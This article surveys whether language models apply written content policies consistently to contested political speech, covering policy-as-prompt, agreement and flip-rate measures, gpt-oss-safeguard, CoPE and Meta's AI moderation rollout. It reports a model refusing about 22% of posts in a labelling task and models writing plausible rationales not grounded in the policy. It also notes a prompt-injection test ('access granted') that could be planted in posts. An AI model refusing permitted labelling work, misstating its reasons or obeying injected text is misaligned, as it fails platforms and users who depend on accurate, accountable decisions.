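# Can language models apply written content policies consistently to contested political speech?

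## How a written policy becomes a language model's decision

Content moderation means deciding which posts may stay on an online platform. Platforms write rules about threats, nudity, spam, hateful speech and other matters, and these rules have grown long. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,014 words in the policy of the social network Bluesky, 9,412 at X, 10,643 at TikTok and 26,298 at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. People cannot check every post against policies of that length. According to *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026), machine-learning classifiers now screen posts first on almost all major platforms, while people mostly review edge cases, hear appeals and label training data.

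A newer method, called policy-as-prompt, puts the text of a content policy in a large language model's instructions and asks the model to label posts under that policy. A large language model is a program that has learned to predict the next word from a large amount of text and can follow instructions in ordinary language. The hardest posts for this method are contested political speech, which means posts about parties, officials, policies or politically disputed groups where informed people disagree about whether they break a rule.

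Suppose a platform adopts this invented rule:

> Remove posts that describe people as subhuman because of race, religion, nationality or party. Allow criticism of parties and officials, however harsh.

One user writes, "Republicans are a cancer on this country", and another writes the same sentence about Democrats. The two posts are a matched pair, identical except for one feature, here the party named. The platform can use its rule to reach a decision on them in two ways.

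### The older pipeline

The established route puts human judgement between the rule and the machine. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, describe it as a chain of steps. Policy staff turn the rule into guidelines for annotators, the people who will apply it to sample posts. The annotators mark each sample as a violation or as allowed. Engineers then train a classifier on the marked posts, which means adjusting the program's internal numbers, its weights, until its outputs match the annotators' marks as closely as possible. Finally the engineers choose a threshold, and the platform acts on any new post that scores above it. In symbols, the classifier estimates

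$$p = \Pr(\text{violation} \mid \text{post}),$$

the probability that a post breaks the policy, given the post. The policy does not appear in the formula. It guided the annotators, and their marks shaped the weights, but the classifier never receives the rule's wording.

Palla and colleagues point out an advantage of this indirect route. Annotators misread rules and classifiers generalise imperfectly, but a large set of labelled examples evens out many of the individual mistakes. The same averaging can hide genuine disagreement. If two of three annotators judge that the Republican post breaks the rules, a majority vote labels it simply as a violation in the training data, and the classifier learns nothing about the third annotator's dissent.

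The route is also slow. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe the timetable inside Meta in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*. Policy makers first label a few hundred examples to fix the standard. Expert reviewers take a couple of months to train and then produce a few hundred labels a week, which often need several rounds of correction, each adding weeks. Getting from a few hundred labels to a few thousand good ones usually takes several months and raises labelling costs at least tenfold. If the rule changes, old labels may no longer be correct, and relabelling past data is often impractical. Striking the word "party" from the invented rule, for example, would put every old label on a partisan insult in doubt.

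Classifiers of this kind are still in use. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free model that takes text or images and returns an overall flag, plus a flag and a score for each category in a fixed list of harms. Developers can change the thresholds but cannot add a rule about political parties.

### Policy-as-prompt

In the newer route the operator assembles a single text, the prompt, from a task instruction, the policy and the post. The model reads the prompt and returns a label, often with a short reason. Liu and colleagues, who study such systems for Meta's own products, write the estimate as a probability that depends on all three parts:

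$$p = \Pr(\text{violation} \mid \text{instruction}, \text{policy}, \text{post}).$$

A language model generates text by assigning a probability to each possible next word. At the point where the model answers, $p$ is the probability it assigns to the word "violation". The platform treats the post as a violation when $p \geq \tau$. Engineers set the threshold $\tau$, a number between 0 and 1, using a separate batch of labelled posts, according to how they weigh wrongful removals against missed violations.

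The policy is now an input, so if "party" is deleted from the rule, the model applies the new text to the next decision with no relabelling or retraining. That is the main attraction of the method, although Neumann and colleagues note that writing, evaluating and trialling a new prompt still takes time.

Reasoning complicates the arithmetic. Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they give the label, and Liu and colleagues found that $p$ then bunches near 0 or 1, because the reasoning already contains the conclusion. One of their remedies is to let the model reason about the same post $N$ times and average the results:

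$$p \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Pr(\text{violation} \mid \text{reasoning}_i, \text{prompt}).$$

If a model judges the Republican post ten times, seven lines of reasoning might end in "violation" and three in "allowed", each with near certainty, so the average probability of a violation is about 0.7. A platform with a removal threshold of 0.5 would remove the post, and one with a threshold of 0.8 would leave it up. A platform that runs the model only once would get a confident answer whichever verdict it received, with no sign that the post was borderline.

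OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), prepared with the safety organisation ROOST, explains how to write prompts for a downloadable model that OpenAI trained to classify text under whatever policy the user supplies. The guide recommends four parts: an instruction, definitions of key terms, criteria that separate violations from permitted content, and short examples close to the boundary. The model can answer with only a 0 or 1, or it can include the number of the rule broken, a confidence level and a sentence or two of justification. The guide also warns against hedging words such as "generally" and "usually".

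Policy length is a constraint. The model gives reasonable output with policies of about 10,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but policies of 400 to 600 tokens worked best in early testing. Meta's 26,298 words far exceed both figures. A platform that followed the guide would have to split its policy into parts and condense each one, and whoever condensed them would decide which qualifications to keep. Palla and colleagues see a general difficulty, because without labelled examples the prompt alone has to convey every nuance. In their own trial, even the policy's layout affected accuracy.

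A platform can also give the model past decisions instead of rules, or alongside them. Majumdar and colleagues compare this to the choice between civil law, which works from codes, and common law, which works from earlier rulings. *Case as Judge* (2026) proposes a system based on past decisions, in which staff implement a policy change by updating the labels on stored precedents, without changing the underlying models.

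An explanation that cites the right rule is weak evidence that the rule produced the model's decision. When Liu and colleagues trained models with a reward for the correct final label, the explanations first shrank from roughly 250 words to fewer than 50. Models that had already learned from worked demonstrations kept a tidy format but wrote plausible rationales to fit the label, some of which were not grounded in the policy. The researchers reduced the problem by also grading the reasoning, so it may be milder in a carefully trained system.

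Both routes are used in practice. OpenAI advises developers that a classifier trained on thousands of examples will probably do its particular task better and more cheaply than gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI itself uses small classifiers to pick out posts that may matter and sends only those to the reasoning model.

### Why careful readers divide over the example

Two moderators can know the invented rule by heart, apply it in good faith, and still disagree about the Republican post.

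They may differ over whom the post attacks. In ordinary political English, "Republicans" can mean the millions of people who belong to the party or vote for it, or the party as an organisation. If it means the people, the ban on describing people as subhuman may apply. If it means the organisation, the post is criticism of a party, which the rule allows however harsh it is. Real policies make the same distinction. Meta's *Hateful conduct* rule, for example, covers attacks on people "rather than concepts or institutions".

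They may also differ over the word "cancer", which can be read as likening people to a diseased growth, and so as dehumanising, or as a worn figure of speech for anything harmful that spreads, such as corruption or debt. Platforms also differ on this. YouTube's *Hate speech policy* counts comparing a protected group to disease as dehumanisation. An earlier version of Meta's rule, still visible in its change log, listed disease among the forbidden comparisons and gave cancer as an example. Meta's current list keeps bacteria, viruses and microbes but has no entry for disease. In January 2025, Axios' *Meta's new policies open gate to hate* reported that Meta had loosened the rule and renamed it from "hate speech" to "hateful conduct". The same metaphor can therefore be a listed violation on YouTube but unlisted at Meta, even when both companies protect the group it targets.

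The invented rule's two sentences can also conflict. A post may both harshly criticize a party and describe its members in degrading terms, and the rule does not specify which sentence takes priority. OpenAI recommends stating which rule should prevail in a conflict and sending ambiguous cases to a person.

A better-written policy would remove some of the disagreement. According to *CoPE* (2025), which presents a small model for policy-based labelling, platforms generally give frontline reviewers black-and-white rules so that decisions depend as little as possible on who is reviewing. A rule that disease metaphors count as subhuman descriptions would settle whether "cancer" qualifies, but not whether "Republicans" are people or an institution. A moderator who considers the phrase ordinary political abuse would now think the rule itself is wrong.

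The invented rule deliberately departs from common practice by including the word "party". Meta's list of protected characteristics includes race, religious affiliation and national origin but not political party, so both posts would probably fall outside Meta's rule. Researchers often follow the same convention. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), a study of hateful posts that combine text and images, expressly excludes attacks based on political affiliation, ideology or policy positions from its definition of hate speech. Results based on such a definition are only indirect evidence of how a model would apply a rule that protects party members.

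The rule treats all parties alike, so both twins should get the same label however a reader resolves these doubts. The pair is therefore a useful test of consistency even when nobody can say which label is correct.

### Four kinds of consistency

"Consistent" can describe several different properties of a moderation system. Each compares two decisions on the same material while one thing varies.

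| Consistency | What varies | What stays fixed | A failure in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| With human moderators | Whether a person or the model decides | Policy and post | Moderators keep the Republican post and the model removes it |
| Across rewordings of the policy | The wording of the rule, with its meaning unchanged | Post and model | The model removes the post under "describe people as subhuman" and keeps it under "call people less than human" |
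| Across political sides | The party named | Policy, model and the rest of the post | The model removes one twin and keeps the other |
| Across models and versions | The model, or the way its provider serves it | Policy and post | Last month's version kept the post and this month's removes it |

A model can succeed on one row and fail on another. A model that removes both twins treats the parties alike but disagrees with moderators who would keep both. A model can also match moderators on nearly all posts while its few errors fall mainly on one party. Two systems with equal overall accuracy may still decide the same posts differently, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. If a platform swapped one such system for the other, its summary figures would not change, but the rule would be applied differently to some users. Version drift is a related problem in which decisions change over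 time under the same policy because the model, or the way it is served, has changed.

Majumdar and colleagues distinguish two kinds of consistency between models. Two models show decision consistency when they give a post the same label, and judgement consistency when they also rely on similar parts of the policy. The difference matters to a user who appeals. If one model removes the Republican post for describing people as subhuman, and another removes it because it misread the post as a threat, the labels agree but the user needs a different defence against each.

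### Labelling a post and refusing a request

Refusing a user's request is a separate act from labeling a post. A chatbot refuses when, for example, it declines to write a post calling Republicans a cancer. When a platform asks a model whether an existing post breaks the rule, the model should return a label. Evidence that chatbots refuse political requests unevenly therefore does not establish that they label political posts unevenly.

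OpenAI's sample spam policy gives each item one label for what it depicts and another for what it requests. "Write a sales blast message with 10 links" contains no spam but asks for some, so it receives a clean depiction label and an adverse request label. OpenAI's programming interface also separates classification from response. A developer can request moderation scores together with a generated answer, but OpenAI says the model "still generates normally" and lets the developer decide how to respond to the scores. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models (2026)* formalizes the distinction with one function for whether a text is toxic and another for whether the task is inadmissible. A request to rewrite an abusive sentence politely scores 1 for toxicity and 0 for inadmissibility, so refusing it is an error. The study concerns rewriting, but the same logic applies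 to moderation, where offensive input is normal.

The two acts get mixed up when a model refuses to label a post. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* asked nine models to classify image posts for hate. Eight declined less than 1% of the time, while GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, declined 261 posts, or about 22%. The main scores exclude refused posts. Recasting the task as a courtroom debate with a prosecutor, a defender and a judge reduced GPT-5's refusals to 77, so the framing of the task had a large effect on how often it refused.

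How an evaluator counts refusals can change the result. By the study's reference labels, 109 of the 261 posts GPT-5 refused were not hateful, and a platform that treated every refusal as a removal would have taken down all 109. Leaving refusals out is also a problem, because the model is then scored only on the posts it didn't refuse. Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025), in *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, found that the model refused 144 of 487 memes, and they say they calculated their standard scores on the other 343, about 70% of the total. It is safer to report refusals as a separate outcome and, in a test with matched pairs, to report them for each party.

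### Measuring agreement and error

Scoring a model's decisions requires a reference label for each post, which is the answer counted as correct. Human moderators or experts usually set these labels. A model makes a false removal when it decides that a post labeled as allowed breaks the policy, and a missed violation when it decides that a post labeled as a violation is allowed. On contested posts, whether a decision counts as an error depends heavily on the reference label. For example, if three moderators vote two to one that the Republican post breaks the policy, a model's decision to remove it counts as correct, but it would count as a false removal if one of those two moderators had voted the other way.

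Missed violations and wrongful flags harm different people, and a single error total can hide a shift from one to the other. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for language models used as moderators, reports them separately. On one of its tests, OLMo-2-7B, a small open model, missed 80% of violations and wrongly flagged 3% of permitted items. When the researchers swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", the model missed 2% of violations and wrongly flagged 73% of permitted items.

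Raw agreement is the share of posts on which two raters give the same label. It is easy to understand, but it makes raters look more consistent than they are when violations are rare. If two raters each flag 50 of the same 1,000 posts and only 20 of the flagged posts overlap, their raw agreement is still 94%.

| | Rater B flags | Rater B allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A flags | 20 | 30 | 50 |
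| Rater A allows | 30 | 920 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The raters agree on 20 + 920 = 940 posts, a raw agreement of 94%. Most of that would have come about anyway. Two raters who flagged 5% of posts at random would both flag a post 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time and both allow it 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time, which makes 90.5% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement and rescales what remains, so that 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level:

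$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.94 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} \approx 0.37,$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. The table explains the drop. At least one rater flagged 80 of the posts, and the two agreed on only 20 of those. If rater A supplies the reference labels, rater B has falsely removed 30 of 950 permitted posts, about 3%, and missed 30 of 50 violations, or 60%.

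The same pattern appears in real data. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a study of comments under online news articles, one language model flagged 7.5% of 60,668 comments. Its raw agreement with the reference labels works out to about 90%, but its kappa was 0.31, and it missed about 63% of the comments those labels marked as toxic. Other models scored between 0.24 and 0.33 on the same sample. High raw agreement can also be well above chance. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), two annotators sorted chatbot replies into compliance, partial refusal and refusal, and agreed on 95.8% of them, little more than the raters in the worked example. Their kappa was 0.84 because the replies were spread more evenly across the categories, so chance would have produced agreement only about 73% of the time.

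The problem is severe on live platforms, where few posts break any rule. Majumdar and colleagues had people label 1,000 random Bluesky posts and found 2.7% unsafe. A program that allowed everything would agree with those labels 97.3% of the time but have a kappa of 0. Kappa depends on how common violations are, so values from different collections of posts are hard to compare. It also does not show whether the errors are mostly false removals or missed violations, so a useful report gives the rate of each alongside kappa.

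Comparisons across wordings, parties or models require a different measure, the flip rate. This is the share of posts whose label changes when something that should not affect the label changes, and calculating it requires no reference labels. If a model labels 100 matched pairs of posts and gives the two posts different labels in 12 of the pairs, the flip rate is 12%.

Some of those flips may be noise, since a model can answer the same prompt differently on two occasions. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, correct for this. Their subject is models that judge the conduct of AI agents, but the method suits posts equally well. They run an identical prompt three times, measure how often the verdicts differ, and subtract that rate from the flip rate under a reworded policy:

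$$\text{excess flip rate} = P(\text{flip after rewording}) - P(\text{flip on a plain rerun}).$$

If rewording the invented rule changes 12% of labels and simply rerunning the prompt changes 4%, the wording accounts for 8 percentage points.

A model that allows every post never flips, so a low flip rate does not prove good judgement. Weng and colleagues therefore add a test in which the policy's meaning does change, from strict to lenient, and check that the verdicts move in the expected direction. For the invented rule, a suitable change would be to ban descriptions of people as "subhuman or a disease". A model that follows the policy should then be more inclined to remove each of the two posts about cancer, by the same amount.

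## The view that models apply policies at least as well as people

People who favour language models as moderators usually start from the weaknesses of human review. A large platform spreads its decisions over hundreds or thousands of reviewers, who tire, see distressing material all day and learn rule changes at different speeds. According to *CoPE*, most of them also have little discretion. On this view, a model should be compared with an overloaded reviewer applying an exacting rulebook, not with a judge who has time to weigh a hard case.

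The same model can judge every post against the same policy text, and it applies a changed rule at once, whereas a workforce would need retraining. Auditors can also run checks on a model that they cannot run on people, because a reviewer who has already judged a post cannot judge it afresh. For example, they can test a draft rule on ten thousand old posts before it is adopted, or resubmit last month's disputed posts with only the party's name changed.

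OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) made an early version of this case. Policy experts would label a small set of posts, and GPT-4 would label the same posts from the policy text, without access to the experts' labels. Where the labels differed, the experts would ask GPT-4 to explain its reasoning, rewrite whatever was unclear in the policy and repeat the process. OpenAI expected this to cut the time for a policy revision from months to hours, make labels more consistent and spare moderators some of the worst material. It also warned that training could have left biases in the model's judgements. According to Semafor's *Can ChatGPT become a content moderator*, OpenAI found that the method did better than lightly trained moderators but worse than experienced ones.

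A model that reviews every post may repeat the same mistake on all similar posts, whereas a thousand human reviewers make scattered mistakes. If the model wrongly treats "Republicans are a cancer" as an attack on people, everyone who wrote the phrase loses their post. Supporters of using models can answer that a repeated mistake is easier to find, and that adding one sentence to the policy corrects it everywhere. This answer holds only if the model follows the added sentence, and developers have built several systems meant to do this.

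### Models built to follow a supplied policy

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard comes in two sizes, 120b and 20b, both adapted from the general-purpose gpt-oss models. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) describes it as a public version of an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained that tool on labelling tasks, rewarding it for matching the judgements of human experts, and now uses it to check the output of its products. The company often launches a product under a strict policy, then relaxes the policy as it learns more about the risks. In some launches, this checking has used as much as 16% of total computing power.

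OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives results on three tests. In the internal one, the model received several policies at once and scored a point only if it matched the reference label under every one of them. The other two used a moderation dataset that OpenAI released with a 2022 paper, and ToxicChat, a public collection of messages that users sent to a chatbot. For these the company gives an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that really are violations) with recall (the share of violations that the model flags):

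$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

| Model | All policies correct | 2022 dataset, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
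| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The specialised training added about 14 points to the larger model's internal score and 11 to the smaller one's. The low figures in the first column partly reflect a harsh scoring rule. With five policies and independent errors, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would get all five right only about 47% of the time. None of the tests isolates political speech. They also compare models with one another on fixed labels, so they don't show how a human moderator would have scored.

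Two other findings raise doubts about the claim that such a system is easy to audit and control. OpenAI did not directly train the model's written reasoning, and warns that it can contain invented material, including misstatements of the policy. Rerunning decisions is therefore a more reliable way to audit the model than reading its reasons for them. The company also tested whether a user's message could get the models to print "access granted" against their instructions. The larger model resisted 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%, both worse than the general models they came from. OpenAI ran this test in a chat setting, which is not the intended use, so the rates may differ in moderation. Still, someone could try the same trick in a post that the model has to label.

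The developers of CoPE, at the company Zentropi and Stanford University, addressed another worry, that a model may have picked up a general sense of what hateful posts look like and apply it whatever the policy says. They trained a nine-billion-parameter model on examples that each combine a policy, a post and the correct label under that policy. The same post appears with opposite labels under different policies, a method they call contradictory example training. With the invented rule, "Republicans are a cancer" would be labeled a violation under a version that protects parties and allowed under a version that does not. A model can get both labels right only by using the policy text.

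The method needs policies that give one right answer for each post. To write them, the team drafted a policy and had another language model reword it without changing its meaning. They then used an automated tool to label the same posts under both wordings. People reviewed only the posts on which the two labels differed, and the team revised the draft to remove the ambiguity. They repeated this until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 above 0.9. They then made stricter and looser versions of the finished policies, and others with small changes such as dropping one protected group.

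The team tested the model on posts and policy versions held back from training. *CoPE* reports an F1 of 91% for the model on hate speech, against 87% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. On incivility towards other people in a conversation, the scores were 90% and 75%. The two models tied at 84% on Ethos, a public hate speech dataset. CoPE was weaker on harassment, where its F1 was 73% and about three in ten of the posts it flagged were permitted. GPT-4o flagged no permitted posts in that test but caught only 17% of the violations.

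These are good results for a model that runs on a single consumer graphics card, though GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is no longer a strong comparison. The team tested only US English and did not audit the model for fairness between groups. For political speech, the choice of policies is a more important limitation. The developers left out rules that require judging whether a claim is true or what its author intended, and political posts often depend on those questions. They also required human readers to agree on each policy, with an F1 of at least 0.9, but contested posts are by definition those that divide informed readers. The developers suggest that this requirement may be useful in itself, because it forces a platform to state its criteria explicitly. Under the invented rule, the platform would have to decide in writing whether a party's name refers to its members.

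Reinforcement learning, the kind of training behind Safety Reasoner, improves a model by rewarding good answers instead of showing it answers to copy. Liu and colleagues applied it to three unnamed moderation tasks from Meta's products. The model answers the same prompt several times, each answer $i$ receives a reward $R_i$, and training then favours answers that beat the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu_R}{\sigma_R + \epsilon}.$$

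Here $\mu_R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose the experts labelled the Republican post "allowed", and one of the model's four answers matches that label. If only the label counts, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The matching answer then gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58, so training pushes the model towards "allowed". If the experts had chosen "violation", training would have pushed the model towards that label instead, so on a contested post the method trains the model to match the judgement of whoever supplied the label.

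Models trained by reinforcement learning on a few hundred examples often matched models trained by imitation on tens of thousands. Reinforcement learning also made answers more consistent. On one task, a single answer from a model trained by imitation was correct 72% of the time, and when the model answered 32 times, at least half of the answers were correct 77% of the time. After reinforcement learning, the figures were 82% and 83%. Asking many times then helped very little, which suggests that the model was giving much the same answer on each attempt.

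But accuracy was uneven. On another task, the best combination of rewards gave an eight-billion-parameter model a precision of 54% and a recall of 71%, so nearly half of what it flagged was permitted. Liu and colleagues write that their method can produce classifiers that surpass average human performance and approach that of experts, but in their experiments they compared training methods and reported no score for human reviewers.

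### Meta's rollout

A Meta report quoted by WYSU (2025), a US public radio station, described language models as operating "beyond that of human performance for select policy areas". Meta (2026) announced in March that over the next few years it would deploy more advanced AI systems across its apps, wherever they consistently outperformed its existing methods, and rely less on outside contractors. The company presented the change as a way to apply human judgement more consistently across billions of posts. It also said that the systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it previously covered about 80 languages. People would still make the most serious decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts.

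The early results in the announcement concern fraud and other severe violations. The systems found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, and helped cut user reports of the most impersonated celebrities by more than 80%. They caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Much of this work can be checked against facts outside the policy, such as whether an account belongs to the celebrity, but no such fact settles whether calling Republicans a "cancer" dehumanises them.

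By June, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarises a *Financial Times* story, language models had taken over more than half of the review requests that would otherwise have gone to people. This figure excludes moderation decisions that would not have gone to human review. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* adds that Meta planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. Meta had trained the models on past decisions by its human reviewers. Such a model can make fewer mistakes than the typical reviewer, because individual reviewers' mistakes tend to cancel out over many decisions, but it would also learn any bias the reviewers shared.

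In November, Meta told the *Guardian* that in its latest tests the systems made on average 13% fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing against violating content, and found 10% more violations (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). If both figures hold, the models improved on both kinds of error, which a platform cannot achieve just by making its rules stricter or looser. But the figures are relative to the human reviewers' results, which Meta's statement doesn't include. The statement also doesn't identify the reviewers, the policies or the languages in the tests.

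It is also unclear which model the figures describe. In June, heise gave the same 13% and 10% in a report that Meta had told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own Muse Spark.

Meta employees, however, told the *Guardian* that the systems often miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay up, according to Harrison Dupré. They also said that "skeleton teams" were left to do the remaining work and that users had a harder time getting mistakes corrected. One employee called human reviewers "kind of essential" for nuanced decisions. Insiders had made similar complaints in June and also said that Meta had too few measures of the models' performance, which Meta denied. In July, *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that users whose accounts Meta had deleted by mistake could often appeal only to more AI, although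 the company had promised in March that people would keep a key role in such appeals.

The employees' accounts do not establish an error rate. The employees were watching colleagues lose their jobs, and human reviewers wrongly remove posts too. But employees may notice a cluster of bad decisions in one language or country that a company-wide test would miss.

Meta replied by citing the test results and users' right to appeal, and said that everyone is subject to the same rules. It called claims of enforcement based on political affiliation "baseless". That answers a charge of deliberate bias, but an unbiased system can still lose nuance.

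### What the average leaves out

The March announcement, the November statement and Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) contain no separate result for political speech. Meta may have published one elsewhere, but the 13% and 10% figures do not show how the models perform on political speech specifically. Soon after the March announcement, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, responded in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues). They welcomed the possible gains, including fewer wrongful removals, but warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They urged Meta to publish test results showing how the models perform across cultures and conflict zones.

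An overall improvement can coexist with a sharp decline on political posts, because those posts may be a small share of the total. In this invented example, the model makes 13% fewer mistakes than people overall and twice as many on political posts:

| | Posts | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 2,000 | 100 | 200 |
| All other | 98,000 | 4,900 | 4,150 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,350 |

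The 200 political mistakes could also fall mostly on one party without changing any number in the table.

Counts from outside groups do not supply the missing data. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that the monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. Monitors also described surges in restrictions around political events in Brazil, Turkey, the EU and the US. The takedown counts do not separate AI decisions from human ones, or wrongful takedowns from justified ones, and some of the rise may reflect better reporting.

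The error rate also depends on the denominator. Meta reported that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items posted in a quarter, most of which nobody would think of removing. Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes* gives a more telling measure for the third quarter of 2025, the share of removals that were correct. It was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, so up to 10% of removals on Facebook and 13% on Instagram may have been mistakes. Both measures cover enforcement of every kind and predate the March announcement.

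Quarterly figures can also hide short failures. In the last quarter of 2025, Meta reported a steady rate of mistakes except for what it called a very brief period, when a bug more than doubled the number of false positives. A similar failure in the last days of an election campaign could suppress many political posts while barely changing the quarterly average.

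## The view that a prompt cannot govern contested speech

Neumann and colleagues conclude that writing a prompt is not enough to govern what a community may say, and they expect this to remain true as models improve. They make two arguments, which need different answers. The reliability argument is that a platform cannot count on a model to follow the policy in its prompt, and cannot find out why when it doesn't. The legitimacy argument is that a model that only labels posts has no authority to settle disputes about political speech, however reliably it labels them.

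### One instruction among several

A platform that rents a model from another company writes only part of what shapes the model's answer. The model's maker sets baseline rules, the platform adds its policy, and any instructions from users rank below both. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) call this arrangement a prompt stack in *Prompt Governance?*, and OpenAI calls its own version a "chain of command".

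Suppose the platform's prompt contains the invented rule, which allows harsh criticism of parties, but the model's maker has told it to treat any comparison of people to a disease as hateful. The two instructions conflict over the post "Republicans are a cancer on this country". Because the maker's instruction ranks higher, the model may remove the post even though the platform's staff meant to allow it. The staff would see only their own prompt, because most makers keep their instructions confidential. A maker can also change its instructions at short notice. Neumann and colleagues argue that what the platform thinks is a hard rule is only one more instruction in a hierarchy, and that higher-ranked instructions may conflict with it.

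The ranking of instructions matters only where they conflict, and a request to label a post often doesn't conflict with any other instruction. A platform that runs its own model, or a downloadable one such as gpt-oss-safeguard, can also read every written instruction the model receives, though not the preferences that training left in its weights.

Neumann, Sargeant and Singh reviewed what 287 papers from 2022 to 2025 claim such instructions can achieve, and the findings are divided. Some studies found that explicit priorities keep a model's behaviour steady. In others, models resolved conflicts between instructions with only moderate accuracy, and sometimes followed a low-ranking instruction more reliably than a high-ranking one. Adding or reordering guidelines could make the output less stable. Several studies also suggest that models follow values their makers built in, such as helpfulness,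 more reliably than values a user writes down. That would be a problem for a platform whose view of political insults differs from the maker's.

The review covers instructions of every kind and does not estimate how often a moderation model departs from its policy. The models in the reviewed papers are also older than the best current ones. Still, the disagreement shows that nobody can predict a model's decisions just by reading its prompt. The reviewers warn that regulators who rely on prompt text risk a "false sense of control".

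### Tracing a bad decision

When a model wrongly removes the Republican post, the platform needs to know what to fix. The cause may be the policy's wording, the model's reading of it, or both, and Palla and colleagues argue that policy-as-prompt makes these hard to separate. It is even harder to say who was responsible, because policy writers, prompt engineers and the model's provider all contributed to the result.

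An experiment can separate the causes if the platform varies one thing at a time. In this invented example, two models each label the same 1,000 permitted posts under two versions of the rule, and the table gives their false removals:

| | Original rule | Rule that defines "Republicans" as the party |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 20 |
| Model B | 20 | 20 |

The original wording causes extra errors only in Model A, so they result from the combination of that wording and that model. The platform could fix the problem by clarifying the rule or switching models. However, the experiment only explains a pattern across many posts. The platform would have to rerun a user's post under the clearer rule to find out whether it was one of the 60 removed because of the unclear wording or one of the 20 that Model A would have removed anyway.

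*Bending the Rules* (Keydar, Mor and colleagues, 2026) suggests a deeper reason why such errors are hard to trace. Legal theory distinguishes rules, such as a speed limit, from standards, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care. The article argues that language models disrupt this distinction because they work through networks of tiny rules, "rules by the millions", that escape traditional oversight. A platform may write one sentence about describing people as subhuman, and the model may in effect apply one rule to "cancer", another to "parasite" and a third to "cancer" in a joke. No one wrote or approved any of these rules, although human reviewers also develop unwritten habits.

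Better measurement could still answer much of the reliability argument. A platform could test the whole stack, including the maker's hidden layers, by checking how the model handles political posts, and repeat the test whenever any layer changes. Palla and colleagues recommend testing each policy in several plausible formats and keeping a "prompt genealogy", a record of changes to a prompt and the reasons for them. They concede that deciding which changes to record is difficult. Even an edit that keeps the policy's meaning can change decisions, but recording every punctuation change would be a burden.

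Neumann and colleagues reply that technical evaluation will still not give "governance guarantees". They are right if a guarantee means certainty about every future post, but human reviewers cannot offer that either. A platform can reasonably act on a measured error rate if it measures the rate for political posts separately. Their objection is stronger when it concerns what people subject to the rules can do about a decision, because an error rate does not measure that.

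### Authority without deliberation

If every version of a model removed both cancer posts every time, however the rule was worded, the reliability argument would no longer apply. Users could still ask who decided that a party's name refers to its members, and how they might get that decision changed.

Huang (2024), in *Content Moderation by LLM*, starts from the fact that platforms restrict speech without the constitutional authority or democratic approval that a state can claim, so they have to earn acceptance in other ways. Correct decisions are only part of that. For easy cases, Huang asks for accuracy, speed and openness. In hard cases, people reasonably disagree about which answer is correct, so legitimacy depends on the quality of the reasons and on whether users can take part. Even expert judges with plenty of time disagree about speech. Of the 43 free-speech cases Huang counts at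 the US Supreme Court in the 20 years to June 2024, 26 drew dissents and seven were decided 5–4. Perfect uniformity on a global platform would also impose one set of values on people who do not share them.

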